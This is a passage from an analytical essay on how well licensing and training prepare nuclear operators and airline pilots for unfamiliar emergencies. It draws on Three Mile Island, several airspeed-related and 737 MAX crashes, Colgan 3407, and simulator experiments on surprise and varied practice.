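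The commission found that the NRC's standard allowed shallow training. A candidate could fail parts of the licensing examination, including the sections on emergency procedures and equipment, and still pass on the average. The same was true of the utility's later requalification examination. The NRC set no minimum level of education for operators and no criteria for the people who taught them. Its licensing branch mostly prepared and gave the first examinations, and occasionally visited reactor manufacturers for informal spot checks. In 1976 the branch did a paper review of B&W's course for operators of new plants and made no comments.

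Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, had the main responsibility for training. The commission found that the training programme's staff were too few and not good enough, and that it taught too little about how a reactor works. Instructors decided the content, although they had no more formal education than the people they taught. The station manager, the unit superintendent and the supervisor of operations took no part in the programme. The NRC had also agreed that the station manager and the unit superintendent did not need a senior operator's licence if they had the training and experience to sit the examination. The company relied on the experience of employees who had worked on naval reactors without even seeking permission to look at their Navy records.

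B&W's training department made up its courses without formal syllabuses or manuals and had little contact with the engineers who designed the plants. Behavioural certification depends on choosing the right tasks to observe. The people who understood how the reactor behaved in a small leak did not choose those tasks, and there was no routine for bringing their knowledge into the simulator or the classroom.

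The commission thought that operators with a firmer grasp of the principles would have done better. The temperature at which water boils depends on its pressure, and the operators had readings of the coolant's pressure and temperature. By comparing them, they would have found within minutes that the coolant was boiling, whatever the pressuriser gauge showed. The commission considered that the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature should have alerted the crew to a loss of coolant.

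The later hours of the accident suggest that education may not be a complete remedy. Engineers and managers with broader technical knowledge joined the crew before sunrise but took hours to accept that the core was uncovered. Some core temperatures that technicians measured that morning were above 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit, but the managers dismissed them because other readings looked impossibly low. The engineers and managers knew enough to interpret the signs correctly, but they already believed strongly that the core was under water, so they distrusted the instruments that contradicted this.

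### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

Another B&W reactor had gone through almost the same sequence 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the feedwater supply failed and the relief valve stuck open. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators shut off the high-pressure injection. After about 20 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so there was much less heat to remove, and the core was not damaged.

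Two crews at different plants, working for different companies, saw the same readings and made the same mistake of not keeping the pumps running. This is the best evidence that the cause lay in what B&W operators learned. The Ohio crew found the leak much sooner, so individual skill or luck probably affected how long the confusion lasted.

Some engineers at B&W understood this straight away. Joseph Kelly, who had visited the plant to study the event, wrote to colleagues on 1 November 1977 to ask whether operators needed better guidance on when to stop the injection. One colleague, Frank Walters, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly given their training. He meant to defend them, but his reply also described the hazard, because any crew with the same training could be expected to do the same.

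Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at B&W, warned in February 1978 that at full power the same actions could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed telling operators to leave the injection on until they had confirmed that the coolant was well below its boiling point. The department that dealt with customers hesitated because continuous injection might fill the system solid, the same worry that had led to the operators' error. In August its manager, Donald Hallman, asked another engineering group to settle the question. He never received a proper answer, and B&W had sent no new instruction to its customers by the following March.

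Other people reached similar conclusions independently. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had analysed small leaks in B&W reactors and found that the pressuriser level could mislead operators about the amount of coolant. B&W received his analysis in the spring of 1978. An NRC memorandum of January 1978 described how a misleading level might lead operators to stop the injection too early, but it stayed inside the agency. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse for more than a year. He got a meeting with two of the NRC's five commissioners only in the week before the accident.

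The Kemeny Commission counted nine times before the accident when relief valves had stuck open at B&W plants. B&W had not told its customers about these failures, and its courses did not draw attention to them, so operators had little reason to think of an open relief valve as a leak.

The operators had never met this kind of accident in training, in a simulator or in an examination, so for them it was fully out of distribution. But the industry already knew about it, and had a written analysis, a correct prediction and a proposed remedy that fitted on one page. Nobody decided to leave it out of the training. The warnings passed between departments that each had a reason to wait for another, and no one was responsible for making sure that other plants learned from an incident at one of them.

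The NRC's priorities also made such warnings look minor. Its safety analysis concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe in the system, because the agency assumed that a plant able to survive this could survive anything smaller. A large break develops so fast that only automatic systems can respond, whereas a small one develops slowly enough for operators to help or interfere. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had already identified small breaks as more likely and as an important part of the total risk, but training and examinations had changed little in response.

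*Three Mile Island* (1980), a General Accounting Office review of eight investigations, found broad agreement that the accident had several causes: equipment faults, poor designs, inadequate training and inadequate procedures. The office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important given its strategy.

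### Could anyone have anticipated it?

Both inquiries concluded that the main problem lay with people and organisations. Rogovin's team found the fundamental failing in the management of complex systems, not in the technology. The Kemeny Commission accepted that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but traced those actions to training, procedures, the control room and the failure to learn from earlier events. It wrote that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable" as long as these deficiencies went uncorrected. Above all, it called for changes in the NRC's attitudes.

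Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had written a paper for the commission, thought the inevitability had a deeper cause. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that technologies with two properties will produce serious accidents however well people run them. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that are hard to see, often through shared equipment or indirect measurements. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause. In such a system, small failures will sometimes combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anybody understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that it follows from the nature of the system, not that it happens often.

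Perrow's leading example is Three Mile Island, where within 13 seconds the plant had trouble in the feedwater purifier, closed valves in the backup lines, a stuck relief valve and a misleading light. Each fault was minor, and the designers had allowed for most of them separately. He thought it unfair to say that the operators should have recognised a loss of coolant, because the pattern became obvious only after investigators had spent months on it. At the time, the crew had a reasonable theory that explained only some of the readings, and any rival theory would also have left some unexplained.

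Perrow also doubted that one organisation could prepare people for both tight coupling and complexity. Tight coupling leaves no time to think, so operators need drilled responses, but complexity requires them to be free to investigate and to depart from the drill when it does not fit. The rule against going solid illustrates this problem, because the crew applied it quickly and consistently even though it was the wrong rule.

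Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, replied in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that even this accident does not fit Perrow's theory. He argued that management failures, particularly in passing on information, explain it as well as they explain many other disasters. Davis-Besse strongly supports him. Engineers had described the interaction in memoranda a year before the accident, so it could have been anticipated. Hopkins also noted that Perrow wanted to lift the blame from the operators, and that a management explanation does this equally well.

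Perrow told the Davis-Besse story in his book and argued that large technical organisations produce warnings all the time, and that only an accident shows which of them deserved attention. This partly answers the claim that B&W's managers were unusually careless. But the argument is weaker here than in most cases, because Dunn had described an event that had already happened, given its likely consequence at full power and explained what operators should do.

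Another group of researchers, among them Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), questioned Perrow's theory by studying organisations that run complex and dangerous operations with very few serious failures, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited this record to constant training, spare capacity and letting the people with the most relevant knowledge take decisions. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents, some involving safety devices that had created new hazards, and concluded that the record supported Perrow more than his opponents. Counting accidents cannot settle the dispute, though, because Perrow gave no measure of complexity or coupling and no rate at which normal accidents should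 occur.

Perrow's more general claim still holds despite Hopkins's criticism of the example. Dunn and Michelson foresaw one combination of faults, but that does not show that somebody will foresee the next. In a system of 1,000 components, nearly 500,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of three can fail together, and a nuclear plant has far more than 1,000 components. No syllabus or examination can cover more than a tiny fraction of these combinations.

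But operators may not need to foresee the combination to respond safely. Dunn's proposed instruction depended only on the temperature and pressure of the coolant. A crew that followed it would have kept the pumps running at Davis-Besse and at Three Mile Island without knowing that a relief valve was open. The instruction was an early step towards the symptom-based procedures that the industry adopted after the accident. Such instructions reduce a vast number of possible faults to a few plant conditions, which a simulator can reproduce and an examiner can test. They still rely on engineers to identify those conditions correctly and on instruments to measure them. At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the most important condition, the level of water over the fuel.

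## Which other accidents fit the pattern, and which do not?

False readings had also misled airline crews long before Air France 447. An accident of this kind supports the argument about licences only if the crew held valid qualifications, the emergency differed from anything in their training and tests, and that difference explains their mistakes. Few accidents clearly meet all three conditions.

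### False speeds in 1974 and 1996

On 1 December 1974, Northwest Airlines flight 6231, a Boeing 727, left New York for Buffalo with only its three crew on board. They had not switched on the heaters for the speed probes, and ice blocked the probes during the climb.

The speed reading rose, whereas on flight 447 it fell. If ice closes the drain holes as well as the opening, the tube traps air at a fixed pressure. The outside pressure falls as the aircraft climbs, so the difference between the two grows and the display shows a rising speed, regardless of the aircraft's actual speed.

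One pilot remarked that they were doing 340 knots while climbing at 5,000 feet a minute, and a colleague put this down to the empty aircraft's light weight. The crew raised the nose to hold the speed down, which made the aircraft climb faster and the false reading rise further. An overspeed warning sounded, followed about ten seconds later by the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column when a stall is near. The crew mistook the rattling for Mach buffet, the shaking of an aircraft that is flying too fast, and pulled up again. The 727 stalled at about 24,800 feet with more than 400 knots on the display, and hit the ground less than a minute and a half later.

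The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, reported in 1975 that the crew had reacted wrongly to the false speeds and then failed to recognise the stall. It recommended that pilots learn to use attitude, the angle of the nose and wings to the horizon, whenever they doubt an instrument that depends on the air pressure sensors. Gyroscopes measure attitude, so ice in a probe cannot affect the reading. The manoeuvre the Air France pilots practised applies the same idea. By 2009 the fault, the stall it could lead to and the remedy had been publicly known for more than 30 years.

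Birgenair flight 301 crashed on 6 February 1996, a few minutes after leaving Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic, and all 189 people on board died. The aircraft was a Boeing 757 that had stood unused for about three weeks. Something, most likely a wasp's nest, had blocked one of its three speed probes, though nobody recovered the probe. The captain had 24,750 flying hours, 1,875 of them on the type. He noticed during the take-off run that his speed display was not working but continued.

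During the climb, the captain's airspeed display began to show a speed, which rose towards 350 knots for the same reason as in 1974. The first officer's display correctly showed about 200 knots and falling. The captain decided that both were wrong. The autopilot took its speed from the captain's side, so it raised the nose and reduced thrust to slow an aircraft that was already too slow. After an overspeed warning, the captain reduced thrust further. Then the stick shaker started. The first officer and a relief pilot suggested ways to recover, but the captain did not act on them until about 20 seconds before impact.

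The Dominican investigators blamed the crew for not recognising the stick shaker as a sign of an imminent stall and for not carrying out the recovery. In simulator trials after the accident, many experienced pilots found simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings very confusing, which made the crew's failure look less unusual. The FAA then required training to cover a blocked probe, and asked Boeing for an alert telling both pilots when their airspeed readings disagree.

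In both accidents, qualified pilots believed a false speed because the emergency differed from their training. Pilots normally meet the two warnings separately, and the warnings call for opposite responses. But both emergencies also resulted from ordinary lapses. Switching on the probe heaters is a routine checklist item, and abandoning a take-off is a standard exercise in pilots' proficiency checks. The Birgenair captain could have stopped on the runway without diagnosing the fault. The accidents therefore fit the pattern only from the moment the false readings misled the crews.

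### Air Algérie 5017 and the Swiftair verdict

Air Algérie flight 5017, operated by the Spanish airline Swiftair, crashed in Mali on 24 July 2014 with 116 people on board. The aircraft, an MD-83, stalled in cruise at night after ice crystals had probably blocked its sensors, much as on flight 447, but its speed displays were working.

The blocked sensors measured the pressure at the front of the engines. The automatic thrust control estimates an engine's thrust from the ratio of the pressure at the back to the pressure at the front. When ice made the front reading too low, the ratio came out too high, and the system held the thrust below what the aircraft needed for level flight. SKYbrary's *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014*, a detailed summary of the official inquiry by the Malian authorities and the BEA, reports that the speed fell for several minutes while the autopilot held the aircraft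 at 31,000 feet by raising the nose. The crew had been steering around storms and had trouble reaching air traffic control, and they apparently did not notice.

The stick shaker started at 200 knots, only about three seconds before the stall. The crew did not disconnect the autopilot until 25 seconds after that stall warning, when the angle of attack had reached 25 degrees. From then on the control inputs were mostly nose-up, as on flight 447. The cockpit voice recorder was faulty and its recording was unusable, so nobody knows what the pilots thought was happening.

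On paper, the crew was very experienced. The captain had 10,007 hours on the type and the first officer had 6,180. Each had flown more than 40 flights from Algiers since late June, so they were in practice at everyday flying.

Their preparation for a stall was much weaker. According to Algérie360's *Crash du vol Air Algérie au Mali* (2026), the official report found that Swiftair had given neither pilot any training or check in approaching and recovering from a stall, and had scheduled the session for November 2014. They may well have practised stalls at Spanair, where both had flown the type for years until the airline closed in 2012. Even a session before the accident might not have helped much. The investigators asked the authorities to make sure that simulators for the MD-80 (the family that includes the MD-83) reproduced the late stall warning and an autopilot that stays engaged after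 the stall.

On 28 September 2026 a Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair of manslaughter and fined it 225,000 euros, the same maximum fine that Air France and Airbus had each received in May. The court held that negligence in the crew's training had certainly contributed to the accident, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). ABC Color's *Francia condena a 225.000 euros a la española Swiftair por siniestro aéreo* (2026) reported that the presiding judge spoke of "general negligence" and that the court rejected Swiftair's argument that Boeing's manuals and technical defects were to blame.

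The findings seem to have been narrower than that phrase suggests. HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă*, which relays a Reuters report, says the court dismissed some of the prosecution's claims about inadequate training. The court did find that the captain had not had his skills properly checked, and that the crew had not flown the required number of refresher flights after a period of inactivity. Prosecutors had also said that the captain missed a compulsory refresher on anti-icing, according to Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d’Air Algérie*.

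Swiftair maintains that its training met the standards in force. MyJoyOnline's *Families welcome guilty verdict over Mali crash that killed 116* reported that its defence called the French investigation "a botched job". A Spanish court had dropped the case in 2016. The conviction is not final, because the court gave the company ten days to appeal.

If the court is right, the case is weaker evidence against behavioural certification than it first appears, because the captain's qualification rested partly on a check that was not carried out properly. We can't learn much from such a check about how well a complete one predicts performance. If Swiftair is right that its programme met the standards, then the standards allowed two pilots to fly for months without a recent test in the one skill they turned out to need. The preparation was at fault on either account, but the accident is a clear example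 of a valid licence giving too little information about a pilot's abilities only if Swiftair is right.

The emergency was also less strange than the one on flight 447. The crew did not have to work out which instrument to believe, since a glance at the speed would have shown the problem, and watching the speed is part of every flight. The inquiry blamed workload, not unfamiliarity, for their failure to notice the falling speed. Six weeks earlier, another Swiftair crew had lost speed in cruise in an MD-83, in daylight and above the cloud. They noticed, lowered the nose and switched on the anti-icing before the aircraft stalled, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident McDonnell Douglas MD-83 EC-JUG, Sunday 8 June 2014*. The Algiers crew's lack of practice matters more for the last three minutes, when the warning came late and the autopilot kept pulling the nose up.

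### The two 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are harder to classify because an automatic system on the aircraft counteracted the pilots. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, a sensor on the left side of the nose gave a false, very high angle-of-attack reading, and the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by pushing the nose down.

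Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s at steep angles. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. When that sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS started again after a five-second pause if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

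The Lion Air pilots held the ordinary 737 type rating, which also covered the MAX. Pilots moving from the previous model needed only a short computer-based course on the differences, with no simulator session. Neither the course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS. No check could have tested what the pilots knew about it, because Boeing had not told them it existed.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that this would not matter, because pilots who had never practised for an MCAS failure would use a response they had practised for another fault. The failure would look like a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail surface moves without a command. 737 pilots know by heart to hold the column and, if the movement continues, turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches.

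The MCAS failure only partly resembled the runaway stabiliser practised in training, which usually keeps moving, because MCAS stopped and started. The false angle-of-attack reading also set off the captain's stick shaker as soon as the aircraft left the ground, and made the speeds and altitudes displayed to the two pilots disagree. In September 2019, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS movement without simulating these other alerts. Air France's simulator exercise similarly left out the alerts that would accompany a real failure.

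On flight 610, the captain reversed the nose-down trim more than 20 times without using the cutout switches. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who applied less nose-up trim, and the aircraft dived. The evening before, another Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 report. Several concerned Boeing, including its assumptions about how pilots would respond, its reliance on a single sensor and the missing information about MCAS. Others concerned maintenance, including the fitting of a wrongly calibrated sensor and a report from the previous crew that left out much of what had happened. The committee also found weaknesses in how the crew flew by hand, used checklists and communicated, which instructors had already noted in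 training. The first officer, for example, took several minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

This last finding complicates a case that otherwise fits the pattern well. Nobody had told the crew about this kind of fault, which explains why they treated each nose-down movement as a separate event. But their training records already showed difficulty with a standard checklist, so part of their behaviour was predictable, and the pilots still had valid qualifications.

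The fault was publicly known before the Ethiopian accident. In November 2018 Boeing had issued a bulletin, and the FAA an emergency directive, telling crews to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading led to unwanted nose-down movement. The directive changed the flight manual but did not require simulator practice, so a crew could have read the procedure without ever rehearsing it.

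The pilots of flight 302 did use the cutout switches, within about two minutes of the first alerts. By then MCAS had moved the tail surface a long way, and the aircraft, still at take-off thrust, was accelerating past its maximum operating speed. With the electric trim off, the crew had to turn a wheel by hand to move the surface back, but the force of the air at that speed made the wheel too stiff. After about two and a half minutes they turned the electric trim on again and gave two brief nose-up inputs. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

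The directive had included a way to avoid this problem, in a note saying that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the column before they moved the switches. The note did not stress how hard the wheel might become to turn if they did not. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that MAX simulators had not reproduced these forces correctly, so a crew that had practised in one might have misjudged how easy the wheel was to turn.

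The investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause and criticised the training Boeing had provided. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the report should have added the crew's inadequate use of the electric trim and their failure to reduce thrust, because they could still have recovered the aircraft with the procedures of the time. French investigators, who had helped read the flight recorders, also thought the crew's performance deserved more attention in the report.

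National interests may have influenced what each side emphasised. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft, although the NTSB had already criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019. The two accounts also address slightly different questions, since the Ethiopian report explains why the aircraft was in danger and the NTSB's comments concern whether this crew could have saved it.

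According to the NTSB, much of the failure fell within what crews are tested on. The memory items for unreliable airspeed on the 737 include turning off the automatic thrust and setting moderate power, which would have kept the speed down and made the trim wheel easier to move. The crew had the symptoms of that fault from the first seconds, but they also had a continuous stick shaker, which implied that the aircraft was too slow. Reducing thrust meant disregarding that warning. The difference between the emergency and the training probably explains much of the delay, but this accident is a less clear example than Lion Air because the cause and the essential steps had been published four months earlier.

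### Colgan Air 3407

On 12 February 2009, less than four months before the loss of Air France 447, a Colgan Air crew stalled a twin-propeller Bombardier Q400 on the approach to Buffalo. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The instruments were correct, no system failed and no unexplained force moved the controls.

The aircraft was flying in light icing, and as a precaution the crew had set a switch that makes the stall warning come on at a higher speed. They had not chosen a higher approach speed to match. While they lowered the landing gear and slowed down, neither noticed how quickly the speed was falling. The stick shaker, which warns of a stall, started at 131 knots, while the aircraft was still well above its stall speed. The captain should have lowered the nose and added full power. Instead he added only some power and pulled the column back, which stalled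 the aircraft. A device called a stick pusher then moved the column forward three times to lower the nose, and each time he pulled against it. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which reduced the lift. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the warning began.

Both pilots had practised responding to a stall warning in the simulator, and every airline pilot had to show the response in checks. The NTSB concluded in 2010 that the captain's response should have been automatic, but that his actions were consistent with startle and confusion, not with his training. It thought it unlikely that he was applying a different procedure, for ice on the tail, in which the pilot does pull back. Fatigue probably affected both pilots, but the NTSB could not determine how much.

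A few features of the event did lie outside the training. In the simulator, pilots knew the warning was coming and practised only the approach to a stall, not a full one. Colgan's pilots did not practise with the stick pusher in the Q400 simulator. Examiners also commonly expected a recovery with very little loss of height, which could teach pilots to hold the nose up. The NTSB found that the industry's training had not fully prepared this crew for an unexpected stall. But these gaps matter most after the stall, and the decisive error came before it, when the captain first pulled back on the control column in response to a warning he had practised for.

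Colgan therefore makes it harder to blame novelty for the other accidents. If a qualified captain can mishandle a familiar warning, some of the crews who failed in unfamiliar emergencies might have failed in familiar ones too. To show that novelty made the difference, researchers would have to compare how often crews fail in each kind of emergency.

The case does not restore confidence in the licence either, because the captain had passed a test of almost exactly this task and still failed at it when it mattered. One failure among a very large number of flights does not make the test worthless, but it means the argument's conclusion could be right for a different reason, because checks may be an imperfect guide even to the tasks they contain.

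He had failed several practical tests during his career before passing them at a later attempt, and had not told Colgan about all of these failures when he applied. As with the Lion Air crew, observed behaviour had given some warning. This counts against the broad claim that tests reveal little about how people will act in an emergency. Part of the problem is that a licence reduces years of test results to a single pass.

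Real emergencies come without notice, so if lack of notice is enough to put an event out of distribution, nearly every emergency qualifies. The claim that crews fail outside the tested range then becomes almost impossible to check. This is a problem for anyone who defends the argument by saying that the Colgan crew faced something new because nobody had told them to expect a stall warning that evening. The claim is more useful when we specify what the test left out, such as the alarms and messages on flight 447. When the captain first pulled on the column at Buffalo, the main thing the test had left out was surprise.

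## Why does practised skill fail when an emergency is unexpected?

The Colgan captain had practised the right response to a stall warning, but he did the opposite when the warning came unexpectedly. Psychologists have tried to reproduce such failures in flight simulators, where they can give many pilots the same emergency and control what the pilots expect. The experiments are small (16 to 45 pilots each), but they can separate causes that occur together in an accident.

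### The same emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published the best-known of these experiments in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). In a realistic simulator, 18 working Boeing 747 pilots dealt with emergencies that airlines train for: a stall, an engine failure during take-off, and wind shear, a sudden change of wind near the ground. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies arrived as they do in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in situations that differed from the usual exercises, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, and their responses varied much more from one pilot to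 the next.

These pilots responded faultlessly when the emergency came in its familiar form, so it is hard to argue that they had never learned the responses or had forgotten them. Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills do not train pilots to recognise an emergency. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure practises the response without having to work out that an engine has failed. The exercise that the Air France pilots flew was also briefed in advance, so it did not train recognition either.

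However, the unfamiliar versions changed at least two things at once. The pilots did not know when the emergency would come, and its signs looked different. Casner's team did not report a measure of the pilots' surprise, so the experiment cannot show whether they struggled because the event was sudden or because they did not recognise it.

### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different reactions, though accident reports often use the terms interchangeably. Startle is the brief bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what he observes. A speed reading that gradually becomes inaccurate can surprise a pilot without startling him, and a bang can startle him even if he knew it was coming.

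Startle and surprise are thought to harm performance in different ways. Startle causes stress, which takes up working memory and can disturb the control of movement. After a surprise, a pilot has to revise his understanding of the situation, which psychologists call a frame, before he can choose the right action. The frame guides which instruments he looks at and how he interprets them, and replacing it takes deliberate effort. Stress makes that effort harder, so a pilot who is both startled and surprised is worse off than one who is only surprised.

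Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch institute TNO, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of surprise. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes how 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, faced the same stall twice. They were first briefed on the standard recovery procedure and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. In the test, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose upwards.

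On one of the two runs, the experimenters told the pilots in advance when the stall would come. On the other, they let the pilots believe that the stall exercises were over and a study of sensory illusions had begun. Just before the surprise stall, they also asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale next to the throttle levers, which made them look away from the instruments. Half the pilots did the surprise run first and half did it second, so practice could not explain the difference.

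The researchers scored four parts of the recovery, including whether the pilot began by pushing the nose down and whether he avoided setting off the stall warning again by pulling up too early. No pilot did better when surprised. Six met the same number of criteria both times, six met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer. In total, the pilots missed 27 more criteria out of a possible 80 when surprised, though they had practised the manoeuvre within the previous hour or so. One said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

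Surprise made the pilots follow the procedure less well, but all 20 still recovered without losing a dramatic amount of height or flying too fast. They rated themselves as more startled as well as more surprised, so the experiment did not completely separate startle from surprise. But their anxiety ratings hardly differed, and their hearts sped up by about 14 beats a minute in both runs, which suggests that fear was not the main reason for the difference. Looking away from the display probably accounts for some of the difference, though some pilots thought this was a realistic distraction.

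A larger group of pilots did worse in a test for the FAA. For *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (2014), Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues briefed 45 airline pilots on the new stall procedure, then asked them to fly an approach to Washington's Reagan airport, telling them it was for familiarisation. At 2,100 feet a 74-knot tailwind stalled the aircraft. All the pilots agreed that they were surprised. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept the nose-down input until the stall warning stopped.

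This result is harder to interpret than Landman's because Schroeder's team did not also test the same stall with a warning beforehand. The procedure was also new, so some pilots may have reverted to the older habit of adding thrust and losing as little height as possible. A briefing alone is unlikely to remove that habit.

The evidence on startle is less direct. In *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (2016), Martin, Murray and colleagues argued that a startle does more harm when the threat persists, as in an aircraft emergency, because the continuing danger adds to the stress response. They found that pilots responded more slowly to an event when a startling stimulus came with it. Their scenario did not require the pilots to deal with something they had misunderstood, so the study shows that startle can delay a response, but not that it causes pilots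 to choose the wrong action and persist with it.

### Skills, rules and reasoning

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people control complex systems such as nuclear plants, offered a more general explanation in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). He distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly with little conscious thought, as when a pilot keeps the wings level. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a rule from memory or a written procedure, such as the checklist for an engine fire. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to use an understanding of how the machine works to predict what an action would do, and then try it.

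Training lets crews replace reasoning with rules, and rules with skill, which makes their work faster and more reliable. An emergency outside that training forces them to reason again, slowly and with effort, in the conditions that make reasoning hardest. On this account, a crew can be excellent at practised manoeuvres and poor at something new because the two depend on different kinds of mental work.

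The crews in the accidents seldom tried to reason from first principles. They usually acted quickly and with some confidence, and did the wrong thing. James Reason, a British psychologist who built on Rasmussen's levels, explained why in *Human Error* (1990). People strongly prefer recognising a pattern to working out an answer, so they look for a rule that fits before they consider reasoning. When several rules partly fit, people tend to use the one that has worked most often, even if some of the signs contradict it. Reason called these errors "strong but wrong" because the person applies a good rule in the wrong situation.

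The operators at Three Mile Island made this kind of error when they applied their everyday rule against overfilling despite the low pressure. Air France 447 may be another example, if the pilot was holding the nose-up angle he had learned for take-off.

If Reason is right that frequent success makes a rule stronger, then practising one response to one pattern makes a pilot more likely to use it in a situation that only looks similar. More training of the same kind could therefore make some errors more likely.

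The account is weak because it is easy to apply after the event. Investigators know what a crew did, and they can usually find some rule in the crew's training that would have led them to do it. Flight recorders do not record which rule a crew was following, so nobody can check the explanation. An experiment in which the researchers decide what the pilots practise is a better test.

### Varied practice and a new problem

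Landman's group ran such an experiment in 2018 with 20 airline pilots in two groups of ten. The simulator represented a light aircraft with two propellers, a type that none of them flew for a living. If one engine fails, the thrust from the other turns and rolls the aircraft to one side, and the pilot corrects this with the control surfaces. These need fast airflow to work, and below about 80 knots they can no longer hold the aircraft straight against a single engine at high power.

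Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, ten with an engine failure and four with a rudder failure. One group knew which failure was coming and how to respond, and repeated each type in a block with few changes. For the other group, the experimenters mixed up the order and varied the wind, the timing of the failures and, in most cases, the side. The experimenters told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the failure after the first of each pair of runs. Both groups flew for roughly half an hour.

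In the test, the right engine lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each fault but never with both together, and none of the 14 practice runs had included a landing. To land safely, they needed to realise that they would lose control if they slowed down. They could then either keep the speed up or use little power and come in more steeply.

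Nine of the ten pilots who had practised with variety landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had practised predictably. Of the other eight, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse. Adding power is a sensible response to low speed in most situations, so this looks very much like a strong rule applied in the wrong situation. When the aircraft slowed to 80 knots at the end of the circuit, pilots in the predictable group had the working engine at 56 per cent of full throttle on average, compared with 19 per cent in the varied group.

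In another surprise, unrelated to engines or rudders, the pilots' speed display slowly drifted away from the true speed. The two groups did about equally well. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the predictable group 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice had therefore taught the pilots how thrust, speed and control depend on one another, which they could apply in a new situation, but it had not made them better at handling surprises in general.

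The difference in landings is large for such a small experiment, but the test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost control during practice and may have learned more from this than from the variety, although the difference between the groups remained statistically significant without them. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with airline crews in their own aircraft.

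In an Airbus A320 simulator study of 16 pilots, test pilots took an average of 23 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed, while airline pilots took 43. The test pilots may have reacted faster because they spend much of their careers in unusual conditions, but they also differ from airline pilots in how they are selected and in what they expect from a flight.

A later experiment on stall training shows that the kind of variety matters too. Instructors disagree about whether trainees should fly into a stall themselves. This lets them feel how a stall develops, but requires them to ignore warnings they are supposed to act on. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) divided 40 airline pilots into two groups. One slowed the aircraft and flew past the early warnings before recovering. The other began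 in a paused simulation with the aircraft already in trouble, and had to recover as soon as the simulation started running.

All 40 pilots then met an unexpected stall. Both groups took about two and a half seconds to push the nose down, so the feared harm did not appear. The pilots who had flown into the stalls pushed somewhat less sharply and felt more pressed for time. They may have understood the situation better, or lacked practice in acting at once. In a separate test, they seemed slightly better at telling a stall from other events. Four pilots, all from the group that had started from a pause, mistook the shaking of an aircraft at high speed for a stall. The crew of Northwest 6231 had made the opposite mistake, taking a stall for high-speed shaking.

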